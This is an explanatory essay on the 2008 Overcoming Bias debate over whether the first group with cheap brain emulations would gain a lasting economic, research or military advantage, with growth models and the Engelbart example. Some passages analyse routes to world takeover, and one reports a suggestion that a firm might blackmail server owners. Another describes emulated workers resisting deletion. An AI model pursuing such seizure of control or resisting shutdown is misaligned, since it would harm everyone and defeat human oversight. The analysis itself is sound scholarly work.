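# Would the first owner of cheap brain emulations gain a lasting advantage?

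## Brain emulations and the 2008 argument over who gains from them

A whole brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one. A group that did, and could run it cheaply, would own a worker it could copy like a file, and for some time it might be the only group that had one. In November 2008 four people argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what would happen then: Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist; and two guest writers, Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly, and much of the book is about AI that programmers write from scratch. The part on emulations is shorter and more concrete. It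 is about whether the first group with cheap emulations would gain a windfall or a permanent lead.

### What an emulation is and what it needs

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) outlines the procedure, which is to scan a brain automatically, decode its circuitry, turn the result into a program whose functions match the original one to one, and give the program a real or virtual body. The match has to go deeper than behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model will write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. The report calls such a model a simulation.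 An emulation runs the same internal causes as the original brain, so it would find the memory or find that there was none. This difference matters to employers too, because much of a good engineer's job is dealing with problems that nobody has written up yet.

Scanning destroys the brain. Researchers first record what neurons do in the living animal, then fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but to model the cells, researchers must also measure or guess how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between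 computer chips are now tighter limits than processing speed. Even a mouse brain built from simplified neurons would need one or two terabytes of memory, while a top-end chip has 288 gigabytes.

As of a 2025 survey, researchers had complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fruit fly, and partial ones covering about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex. They had also run human-scale simulations, but only as feasibility tests with simplified neurons. A new map of the male fly's nervous system set off a craze for virtual flies playing video games in September 2026, and Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

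### Why a copied worker is unlike a better machine

A power loom automates weaving, but people still have to repair it, sell the cloth and design the next loom. An emulation of a loom designer would do the designing. An emulation of an emulation engineer would work on emulations, and most of the 2008 argument depends on this case.

A firm that wants ten thousand more engineers now has to find, hire and train them. With emulations, it could train one and copy it. Shulman noted that it would be wasteful to teach every copy a new programming language separately. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would also get through a year of thinking in about nine hours. The same hardware could instead run roughly a thousand emulations at human speed, so the owner could choose between more workers and faster ones.

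Emulations would have little commercial importance until they reach the cost threshold, the point at which running one costs less than hiring a comparable human, after adjusting for speed. If an engineer earns $100 an hour, and an emulation of her costs $30 an hour to run but thinks at a fifth of her speed, an hour's worth of her thinking costs $150 and the employer keeps the human. If the running cost halves, the same thinking costs $75 and the employer has a reason to switch. Hanson thought an emulation that cost more than any human wage would have little direct value, whereas exclusive rights to one that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

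The first emulation and the first cheap emulation may be years apart. Miller described how a group with $300 million to spend could rent off-peak computing instead of buying a machine. If it needed only a thousand hours to demonstrate an emulation, it could use something like $3 billion worth of hardware for those hours. The emulation might think at a tenth of human speed and cost far more than it was worth, but it would still show everyone what was coming. Hanson thought that different teams might well be first to build an emulation, first to sell one and first to make one very cheap.

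Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far costs would fall after that. Hanson expected projects to leave out biological detail and then check that the emulated person was still sane, and he thought the first savings of several orders of magnitude would come easily. Yudkowsky doubted this, arguing that a team able to cut the cost of an emulated mind a thousandfold without driving it mad would understand enough to upgrade the mind as well. The scenario would then no longer be about ordinary people running on chips. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably carry far more detail than they needed, and cited Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), in support.

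### UberTool and the order of the posts

Hanson had opened the series on 12 November, before anyone mentioned emulations, with an imaginary company called UberTool. He said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Aiding can be circular, and occasionally a set of tools enters a period in which each one quickly improves the others. These bursts usually fade, and by Hanson's count no more than three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool believes it has found the next one. It plans to sell a few minor patents at most, keep its main improvements to itself, and go on using its tools to improve its tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists, for whom even a tiny chance of such a large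 prize would justify investing, and to consider what would convince them that UberTool had even that chance.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the innovation would have to be on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. He added that he would distrust an UberTool whose people talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in such a tool would not do that.

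On 13 and 15 November Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart's work as a historical test. Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson credited him with the right idea, decades of foresight and a skilled team, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and one team cannot supply them all. On 16 November he listed factors that decide how far the best competitor outruns the rest, including how much information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes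 an input to its own next round of work. He attributed much of the difference between Engelbart and the human brain to recursivity and to the way earlier wins help bring later ones.

Emulations were a natural next topic because an emulation project is a nearly pure UberTool: its tool is an engineer who can improve the tool itself. On 22 November Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom", which described the AI scenario he said he understood best. In it, many projects compete and the world economy speeds up, but no single winner takes over. He assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence would arrive in the meantime. He also thought his conclusions depended little on whether the law treated emulations as slaves, as debtors or as free people renting their hardware.

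Two replies have the same date. Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" used a small growth equation to sketch how a project could put its emulated staff to work on its own software. Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots" predicted that governments would spend trillions on emulation programmes. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take great risks to win, though both would prefer that everyone slowed down. Hanson replied that Miller, Yudkowsky and Shulman were all assuming that people would believe they were in a total war.

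On 23 November Shulman argued that in an open market, copying would push emulations' wages down to subsistence, and each new and slightly more productive model would displace the previous one from its hardware. He imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, on Google's servers, who learn that a rival named Bob has mastered the programming language that is replacing theirs. The Alices can no longer pay their rent, so they expect to be deleted. The owners of the hardware are likely to lose their property unless they can make the Alices accept deletion without resisting, and somebody could use that same control to run an army of emulations.

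Hanson and Yudkowsky kept posting through the end of the month. The two later posts that matter most here are Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", which he had promised in his reply to Miller, and Yudkowsky's answer to it, "Singletons Rule OK", posted on 30 November. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

### Richer, better at research, or better armed

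"Advantage" covers at least three different things in these posts, and the writers often pass from one to another without saying so.

The simplest advantage is wealth. The leader profits by renting out emulated labour for more than it costs to run. Hanson granted that this profit could be enormous, and thought a leading nation might even come to dominate the world about as much as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution. For the advantage to last, the leader would have to keep a larger share of the world's wealth well after its rivals had cheap emulations of their own. If the leader's fortune doubled while everyone else's tripled, it would be richer than before but its share would have shrunk.

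A research advantage means improving emulations faster, or more cheaply, than rivals can. A natural measure is a group's lead, which is how long before its nearest rival it reaches a given capability. Hanson found it hard to see how a lead could be much more than a year, but its value depends on the pace of progress. A group six months ahead has emulations about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's if efficiency doubles every year, and 64 times as efficient if it doubles every month. A research advantage is lasting if rivals fail to close the gap even after they have crossed the cost threshold and can use their own emulated researchers.

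Military power differs from both because it can end the competition. A group that can disarm its rivals, or stop them from building emulations at all, doesn't need to stay ahead for long. A few weeks might be enough, and its advantage is then lasting if nobody can later undo the result.

A group can lead in research, wealth or military power without leading in the other two. Engelbart's team was years ahead in research but gained neither wealth nor power from it. North Korea has nuclear weapons and a small economy. Shulman's scenario links all three, since money buys hardware to run emulated researchers, who make emulations cheaper and more capable, and the emulations eventually operate weapons. Someone could accept the first two steps but doubt the last, or accept that a government would seize the technology but doubt that the research compounds.

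Much of the argument depends on two ideas from economics, opportunity cost and reinvestment. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a thing in one way. If a woman lets her brother live free in a spare flat that a tenant would have rented for $1,200 a month, her opportunity cost is $1,200 a month. Reinvestment is spending returns on more capital, hardware or research instead of on consumption or arms. A taxi driver who spends the year's profit on a second car instead of a holiday is reinvesting. An emulation project that keeps its engineers working on better emulations reinvests their hours, and its opportunity cost is whatever an outside customer would have paid for them.

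Shulman, with whom Yudkowsky largely agreed, argued that once a project can run emulated engineers for less than it costs to hire human ones, it can turn money into better emulations at a rate no rival can match. He thought that selling the technology early would give up this advantage, and that a government that understood the stakes would take over the project, so the lead could end in control of the world. Hanson argued that a cost advantage is a source of profit like any other, and that being rich doesn't make anyone especially good at finding the next one. He thought that rivals with money can do research too, that methods leak, and that fights for total victory happen mainly where people expect them. Miller took a position between the two. He agreed with Shulman that governments would race, but told him that a firm that had fallen behind could borrow whatever it needed to catch up,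 provided lenders expected it to make a profit in the long run.

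## The case that the leader's advantage compounds

### When hardware becomes the scarce input

Shulman imagined a billion-dollar emulation project with perhaps thousands of scientists and engineers, some much better than others. He took Hanson's premise that after the easy early savings, most gains come from many small improvements. Hanson expected the project to start selling once emulations were cheap enough for some skilled profession, because the revenue would be too large to refuse.

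In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman pointed out that emulation engineering is itself a skilled profession. Once emulations can do that work for less than human engineers charge, the project saves money by running another copy of an in-house engineer instead of hiring someone new or working with a competitor. The copy also already knows the project's design, which a new hire would have to learn. The project's growth is then limited by how fast it can get computers rather than how fast it can find experts.

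If the engineers find a way to run an emulation on half the hardware, the project can run twice as many engineers on its existing machines. All of them can look for the next saving, which would enlarge the workforce again. As Yudkowsky put it, the leader gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail" and its advantage snowballs. The staff would also be better on average, since the project can copy its best people. Shulman expected this workforce to exceed the world's AI and neuroscience communities in numbers, intelligence and knowledge.

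The leader's advantage depends largely on how much is left to discover at that point. Shulman thought there would be plenty, because the project would have reached the threshold through substantial progress that a few thousand humans were still making. That follows if software work brought the cost down, but not if the software had been good enough for years and the project was only waiting for cheaper chips. Hanson allowed for both histories in "Total Tech Wars". If scanning and cell modelling are ready early, emulations displace workers gradually as computers get cheaper, but if one group makes the last modelling breakthrough when computers are already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth very suddenly.

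### The growth equation

Shulman put the feedback into a small model. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of standardised researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The emulated staff therefore numbers h·e, and since each member adds one researcher-year per year,

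ds/dt = h·e(s)

He treated h as fixed in the short run and left e(s) open. A convenient choice is e = c·s^a, where c is a constant and a measures the returns to research. Doubling the project's accumulated research then multiplies its efficiency by about 1.4 if a is 0.5, by 2 if a is 1, and by 4 if a is 2.

Write s₀ and e₀ for the starting values, and T for s₀/(h·e₀), which is how long the initial emulated staff would take to match all the research done so far. The solutions are:

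- For a below 1, e = e₀·[1 + (1 − a)t/T]^(a/(1 − a)). Efficiency never stops rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- For a equal to 1, e = e₀·exp(t/T). Efficiency doubles at a steady pace, once every 0.69·T.
- For a above 1, e = e₀·[1 − (a − 1)t/T]^(−a/(a − 1)). Each doubling is quicker than the last, and e goes to infinity at t = T/(a − 1).

Take a project in which 3,000 people have worked for ten years, so s₀ is 30,000 researcher-years, and suppose it crosses the threshold with enough hardware for 30,000 emulated researchers. Then T is one year, and the doublings of efficiency take this long:

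| Returns to research | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| a = 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| a = 2 | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 1.8 months |

With a = 2, efficiency becomes infinite after exactly twelve months. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the result means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it, such as the minimum computation needed to support a person's thinking.

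*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same three cases for AI research from a more elaborate model, again with the dividing line at 1. A sceptic should question the exponent. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea of AI improving itself far beyond human intelligence rests on unsupported growth assumptions. The same objection applies here, because Shulman gave good reasons to expect a large emulated staff but none that establish the value of *a*.

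### What ten times the hardware would do

Shulman thought the amount of hardware could determine what kind of growth the project had. He wrote that steady doubling would require a very specific function e(s), and a different one for every amount of hardware, h. With much less hardware than steady doubling required, improvement would slow to a crawl, and with ten times as much, it would explode immediately.

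If "explosion" means a different shape of curve, the solutions don't support his claim. Hardware enters them only through T, which is inversely proportional to h, so ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner without changing the curve's shape. With a = 0.5, the first three doublings take 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months, so progress is faster but still slows down. With a = 1, the project keeps doubling its efficiency every 25 days. With a = 2, the blow-up comes after about five weeks instead of a year.

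His claim is stronger if he meant doubling at a particular pace, because then c has to match h. With ten times the hardware, a project with a = 1 that had been doubling its efficiency every 18 months would double it every 55 days. It would improve about a hundredfold in a year instead of 1.6-fold, which most people would call an explosion.

A large enough increase in hardware can produce a large early gain even with diminishing returns. Shulman imagined many millions of copies. If the example project had three million emulated researchers instead of 30,000, T would fall to under four days. With a = 0.5, efficiency would be 51 times higher after a year, though it would then take about another year to double again. In a race, the first year's gain could matter more than the later slowdown.

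This assumes that researcher-years are interchangeable. In the equation, three million researchers working for under four days add as much knowledge as 3,000 working for ten years. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote on the subject with Shulman, thought that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten. The owner could partly get around this problem by running fewer emulations at higher speed. Three thousand emulations running a thousand times faster than people would do ten years of thinking in under four days, on roughly the same hardware as three million running at human speed.

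They would still have to wait for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this problem in AI research, where experiments also need computing power. If researchers and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, adding researchers to a fixed stock of hardware soon stops helping. An explosion from software alone would then need returns so high that a constant human staff could also set one off. An emulation project could easily face the same constraint. To find out whether an edited emulation stays sane, the project would have to run it, perhaps for months of its subjective time, on hardware that could otherwise run emulated engineers.

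### Getting the hardware and keeping the method

A government that backed the project could supply the hardware by handing over a large share of the country's server farms. Shulman reasoned that this would be enough to run many millions of copies at human speed, since an emulation would by then cost less than a high-end wage. That conclusion depends on how much hardware the country would have, and he didn't give a figure. If an emulation costs $100,000 a year to run, three million of them need hardware that rents for $300 billion a year, and the country may or may not have that much when emulations first become cheaper than high-end workers.

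Shulman expected that once governments knew a firm had cheap emulations, they would use national security laws to take the technology and carry out the same plan themselves. He also considered what the firm could do if governments left it alone. Hanson had argued that revenue would come slowly, since regulators would need months or years to approve emulated workers and customers would need time to reorganise around them. Shulman answered that the firm could sell what its emulations made. Sped-up emulations could produce music, games and books of extraordinary quality, which the firm could sell online through an existing company without mentioning where they came from. As costs fell, even phone sex lines would profitably fund research. The emulations would never leave the firm's servers, so customers couldn't steal them.

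The firm could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. It might stay anonymous and prove its claim by speed, for example by returning a complex original text moments after being asked. Shulman suggested that it could promise them enormous rewards, or use persuasion, threats or blackmail. But each approach risks exposing the secret, which he had just argued would lead to expropriation.

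Miller suggested that a firm that had fallen behind could borrow in the ordinary way. Shulman replied that lenders have to believe the courts will enforce repayment. He added that a firm can't easily approach lenders without attracting the government's attention. The leader could offer very high interest, but if it succeeded in setting off an intelligence explosion, no court could make it pay, and its creditors would have to rely on its honour.

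Shulman also thought the project had a purely commercial reason to hold back the technology. Suppose an emulation costs $90 an hour to run and customers will pay $100 an hour for its work, so the project earns $10 an hour by renting it out. If a year of in-house research cuts the running cost to $10, the project earns $90 an hour for as long as the price holds. But if it sells the technology in the first year, it will probably lose sole control because intellectual property rights are insecure, and competitors with the same method will push the price down towards cost. Yudkowsky added that many information companies already keep their source code private and sell services based on it.

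The case for waiting weakens as the risk of losing the secret anyway rises. If the project expects a rival to work out the method within six months, the year of research costs it half a year of monopoly profits, and it then enters a market that is already competitive.

### Bringing the supply chain in-house

Yudkowsky argued that most companies with clever tools never pull away from everyone else because they create so little of the progress they use. If a firm creates only 1% of that progress, making its own people 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%, which nobody would notice. Engelbart, for example, could write better software, but he bought his chips and electricity from other people and couldn't improve them.

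In "Total Nano Domination", posted on 27 November, he asked what would change if a group made more of its own inputs. His example was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, including more machines. He thought a computer sent back to 1950 would probably not have let even the Soviet Union take over the world, because computing depends on a supply chain of chip factories. He thought a nanofactory with a library of designs might allow a takeover, because it contains its own supply chain.

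Yudkowsky didn't claim that the first group to build a self-copying machine would automatically win, since it would still have to design weapons or some other means of control. Self-copying also comes in degrees. A machine might make 50% of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. If twenty-five countries were at different points along that path, all still holding nuclear missiles, there might never be a day when one pulled decisively ahead. He was willing to believe in such a gradual transition, mainly because design and debugging would stay hard after manufacturing became easy.

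Emulations remove some of that difficulty, because they do the designing. A group with both emulations and nanotechnology can do its own research and manufacture the resulting hardware. Shulman's equation held h fixed, but if accumulated research also increases the project's hardware, say in proportion to s^b, the two exponents add, and growth is explosive whenever a + b is above 1. Returns of 0.6 on software and 0.6 on hardware would therefore produce explosive growth together, though neither would alone. Hardware improves even without nanotechnology, but if a project has to wait years for a chip factory, its research adds little to its hardware during a short race.

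Yudkowsky's main illustration was a lead of fifty minutes. Emulations everywhere are running at 10,000 times human speed when one state finds an improvement that makes its emulations think 50% faster. Its rivals find the same improvement fifty minutes later. In the meantime, each of the leader's emulations gets about 521 days of thinking, while each of the rivals' gets about 347. Suppose the leader's emulations use the extra time to find two more improvements of the same size. When the rivals get the first improvement, they are running at 15,000 times human speed and the leader is running at 33,750 times. The leader's advantage has grown from 1.5 times its rivals' speed to 2.25 times.

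The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on several assumptions. The emulations must find two large improvements in half a year of thinking, and each must work the first time and take effect at once. Yudkowsky said that today a laboratory result showing a 50% gain is just another news item, because someone still has to build a factory to use it. He also granted that the lead would not compound much if groups traded so freely that most of each group's progress came from outside. He concluded only that such races would be less stable than today's, so a small lead that would now fade could grow instead.

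Yudkowsky also described a one-day lead, in which the first emulations healthy enough to do research begin by fixing their own faults. At 10,000 times human speed, an hour gives them more than a year of working time. If they use that time to reach 100,000 times human speed, the next hour gives them more than a decade. The group could publish its methods and let the others catch up, but it would have to trust every one of them not to be hiding a trick that gives another tenfold speedup. Hanson asked whether this required the team to out-manufacture everyone else within the day. Yudkowsky said no, because a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of power might run more emulations than there were competing human researchers.

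He didn't expect this scenario, because he thought someone would use such powerful computers to build an AI by brute force before emulations mattered. He also said it wouldn't arise if emulations came while computers were still slow, since an emulation running at a hundredth of human speed gives its owner no special advantage.

### Hardware that waits for software

Shulman and Sandberg discuss that last condition in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), a conference paper about AI. They began with a common argument that cheap hardware with the processing power of a brain will arrive within a few decades, that the software will follow, and that human-level AI is therefore likely before 2060. Their response, which Sandberg summarised on his blog in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), was that the outcome depends on whether the hardware or the software arrives last.

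If hardware is the last obstacle to AI, the first AI will run on the biggest machine anyone can afford. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and growth will at first be no faster than the growth of computing. If software is the last obstacle, chips will have kept improving for years while researchers were stuck. Once the software works, the available machines will be able to run many copies of it, or very fast ones, straight away. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". He concluded that an early breakthrough would probably be gradual and a late one sharp. A sharp breakthrough would also bring strong first-mover advantages and an incentive to cut corners on safety.

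He said that an overhang could occur with emulations too, if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck. This would explain why there might be enough idle hardware for millions of copies, which Shulman had mostly taken for granted in his 2008 post. It also gives the argument a condition that people can check in advance. If the first working emulation needs most of a country's computing power, the leader will have no spare hardware to run more copies.

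There is some tension in the argument, though. Sandberg thought software might come late because progress depends on rare insights and slow experiments, which extra researchers do little to speed up. As evidence, he mentioned that hardware had increased a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. If that is why the hardware is idle, filling it with copied researchers might also disappoint. Running them faster should help with the insights but not with experiments that must be done in a laboratory.

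### Which investments compound fastest

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to identify what one would need to know to settle such questions. He borrowed k from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. He sketched three corresponding outcomes. Improvements might run out quickly, sustain steady growth like that of the world economy (roughly Hanson's view, he thought), or cause an intelligence explosion.

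How quickly gains can be reinvested matters as much as k does. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled only every two minutes, because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerged late. Had the immediate neutrons alone given the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compared new sensors and tools to the late neutrons and gave rewritten software as an example of quick reinvestment. An investment that adds 0.1% an hour to a project's abilities, with every gain reinvested, multiplies them about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that multiplies them a hundredfold in the same time. A leader in a hurry would therefore improve its software and rent existing machines before building chip factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) draws the same contrast for present-day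 AI research.

The paper also gives a formula for what happens when researchers run on the computers they are improving. If computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, then researchers twice as fast need nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half, and so on, so the total time never exceeds 36 months. The equation is y′ = e^y (here e is the mathematical constant, not Shulman's efficiency), and its solution reaches infinity in finite time. Yudkowsky didn't offer it as a forecast, and he no longer expected faster chips to matter much. The calculation also leaves out growth in the human effort behind those doublings. He noted that Intel had invested exponentially more researcher-hours in successive chips, though chip performance had grown faster than the investment.

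Yudkowsky's ranking of investments is a problem for the emulation version of the argument. He thought more minds were worth less than larger or faster minds, and that better-designed minds were worth most. His example was a 1999 internet chess game that Garry Kasparov won in 62 moves against a team of more than 50,000 people. A footnote adds that Kasparov could read the team's discussions, which weakens the example. Unlike the team, an emulation project could copy a skill by copying the person who had it. But copying doesn't merge what two emulations have separately learned, so they would still have to explain things to each other. Shulman's equation counts only the number of researchers, the kind of growth Yudkowsky valued least. If emulated engineers learned to improve the minds themselves, the equation would understate what they could do.

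He observed that most laboratories close at night while telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock, and inferred that researchers' own thinking limits the speed of progress in most fields. Faster thinking looks useful for developing emulation software, because so much of the work happens on computers, but it won't shorten an engineer's wait for a new brain scan.

Yudkowsky expected one project to pull away rather than everyone speeding up together. He imagined a few secretive AI projects whose designs differed so much that they could hardly use each other's improvements, and a burst of growth late in the process that turned a seven-day lead into a huge technological gap. Emulations don't fit this picture very well, because they would all be human brains, and a trick for running one cheaply would probably work on a rival's too, if the rival learned of it. But he also thought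 that high enough returns would outweigh every other factor. If a project could fully exploit a discovery in five seconds, it would hardly matter how easily a rival could have used it, because the rival would have to make the same discovery within those five seconds.

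## The case that a cost advantage is only wealth

In Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky), the leading project has rivals about a year behind it, sells to cautious customers and becomes extremely rich. Hanson didn't expect anyone to find and exploit discoveries within seconds.

### How Hanson expected the race to go

Hanson thought an emulation project with a 1% chance of success might well be worth a trillion dollars to society, which implies that success would be worth at least $100 trillion. But investors would collect only a small part of that. He also doubted that anyone could convince a group with a trillion dollars to spend, because too many fools who look smart are already making crazy claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars. At a billion dollars, an attempt would break even on average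 if success brought in $100 billion, and groups would be tempted to try even if imitators were likely to earn more.

Most projects would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their failures what not to try. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Rivals following a different approach would have to retool before they could copy it. But the news would attract enormous investment, and Hanson couldn't imagine very many different approaches, so he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

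Even with many entrants, there may be no close second. If fifty projects each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, but the chance that two or more do is only about 9%. If only one succeeds, the length of its lead depends on how quickly the other forty-nine can switch approaches, so Hanson's estimate relies on the new money and the shortage of alternative approaches. He gave no separate evidence for his figure of a year.

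The leader would next try to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected the large early savings to give way quickly to small, difficult ones. If the large savings run out before an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the leader will get its huge workforce when there are fewer savings left to find. Shulman expected the leader to get that workforce while there were still plenty of savings to find.

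Selling emulations would also take skill at satisfying regulators, managing suppliers and distributors, and getting thousands of small production details right, and the best neuroscience team might be bad at all of these. Hanson thought similar things, such as marketing and competing standards, had decided who got rich from computers. The eventual winner might earn many trillions, enough to make Bill Gates look like "a tribal chief proud of having more feathers in his cap". But he didn't see how it could get far enough ahead to take over the world unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Other groups would keep finding improvements, and the whole economy would settle into a faster rate of growth.

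### Why wealth need not make a better researcher

Hanson told Shulman that his hard-takeoff post "represents a basic economic confusion". His objection has three premises:

1. A project that can make emulations for less than customers will pay earns profits, and profits are wealth.
2. Wealth doesn't necessarily make a group better at finding new ways to get wealth.
3. Anyone with wealth can pay for research.

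He concluded that an advantage in making emulations doesn't necessarily give a group an advantage in making cheaper ones.

The argument works well for most sources of wealth. Striking oil on its farm doesn't make a family any better at finding more. The family can hire geologists to look, but so can a bank, for the same fee.

Shulman denied the second premise for emulations. The leader would own highly intelligent researchers, engineers and managers, who could look for more wealth in a way that oil can't look for more oil. "Those will indeed help you to find new ways to get more wealth!" he answered. He didn't dispute that others could fund research too, but he thought they would get far less for their money, because only the leader would know how to build a cost-effective emulation. If the leader runs an emulated engineer for $20 an hour and a rival pays a human $100, a billion dollars buys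 the leader 50 million hours of work and the rival 10 million. Hanson replied that each of the leader's hours also has an opportunity cost, and Miller replied that a rival with good prospects could borrow more.

The word "necessarily" also makes Hanson's conclusion weaker than it may sound. He showed that wealth alone doesn't produce a research lead, but Shulman could agree and say that this particular kind of wealth does. Hanson therefore needed a reason to think emulations were not a special case, and he argued that they were no more winner-take-all by nature than most technologies that beat competitors on cost. When Yudkowsky remarked that "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity", Hanson agreed. He added that most bursts of self-improvement may be slow, so anyone who expects a particular one to be fast needs an argument for it.

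### Engelbart and the share of progress made in-house

Engelbart's team is better evidence for Hanson than an oil well, because its product was a tool for doing research. Yet as far as Hanson could tell, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because it couldn't have replaced the many small insights of a large community. Hanson knew of small teams that had suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he couldn't recall one that had done it through rapidly improving tools.

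Yudkowsky replied on 26 November that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the software didn't help the writer think of good arguments. Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky compared such gains to a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for the machine. If someone runs it on its own code, it may become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't help it find further improvements.

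Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart's team produced too little of the progress it used. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its output adds only 0.5% to that progress. The gain is 5% if the team's share is 10%, and 25% if it is half. Yudkowsky imagined that the outside world had a thousand times as many brains as the team. If a 50% boost leads to another of 10% and then one of 1%, the team's output rises by two-thirds, from a thousandth of the outside world's to a six-hundredth.

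Copying could raise a project's share of its field's progress. A project with 3,000 people in a field of 300,000 makes about 1% of the field's progress if everyone contributes equally. If it alone adds three million emulated researchers who are as productive as the humans, its share rises to 91%, and a 50% improvement speeds up its progress by about 45%. Yudkowsky said that an UberTool would be "a different story" if it were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work that other people did.

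He also argued that Engelbart failed because there was only one Engelbart, and the software couldn't make its users think as Engelbart did. Projects usually have to rely on a group of different people instead, and his example was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. Forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in it, and more than a year of debate produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. An emulation project could give the whole job to copies of Engelbart.

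For these reasons Engelbart's story is much better evidence about tools than about copied workers. Hanson's point about the community still has some merit. A million copies of one designer won't use a product as a million different customers would, and they may all overlook the same faults.

### What the leader still has to buy

On 27 November, the day Yudkowsky posted "Total Nano Domination", Hanson posted extracts from his essay *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999). He argued that futurists, including those he counted as allies, expect future technologies to be unrealistically self-sufficient. (Autarky means economic independence.) He suggested that people still picture something like the small tribe of their ancestors, which made nearly everything it needed. Modern people are rich because they buy goods from distant specialists, who buy parts and materials from other specialists.

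His examples included space colonies and nanofactories. Manufacturing was then about 15% of GDP, and the physical equipment for it was about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly make only the equipment cheap. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and error recovery, and fitting it all into one device.

He also discussed the "local singularity", in which a small group improves some technology so quickly that it takes over everything. He thought this required that progress in the technology depend only on advances in its own field, which the group could keep making at will, and that great progress in that field be enough to take over the world. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. Computer chips, for example, keep getting harder to improve, but a world that grows richer in other ways can spend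 more on improving them. In the past, small isolated regions grew more slowly than well-connected ones.

An emulation project has to buy chips, electricity and scanning equipment, and its advantage in labour doesn't make any of these cheaper. Suppose labour is 60% of the cost of an improvement. If the leader's labour became completely free, it would still have to pay the other 40%, so it could make two and a half times as many improvements as a rival with the same budget. That's a big advantage, but cheaper emulations couldn't increase it any further. To gain more, the leader would have to improve on its suppliers' products or replace some of them with labour.

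The autarky argument is harder to apply to emulations, as Hanson nearly acknowledged in the essay. He counted software with broad common sense among the dreams of autarky, because ordinary software works only in narrow conditions, but allowed that copying human minds might achieve it. A project with a million emulations could train some as chip designers and others as lawyers. Yudkowsky commented that automating one operation brings only a marginal improvement while humans still control many of the others. But emulations could take over most of the desk work at about the same time. They would still depend on other people's factories, so Hanson's argument is stronger for hardware and laboratory work than for software.

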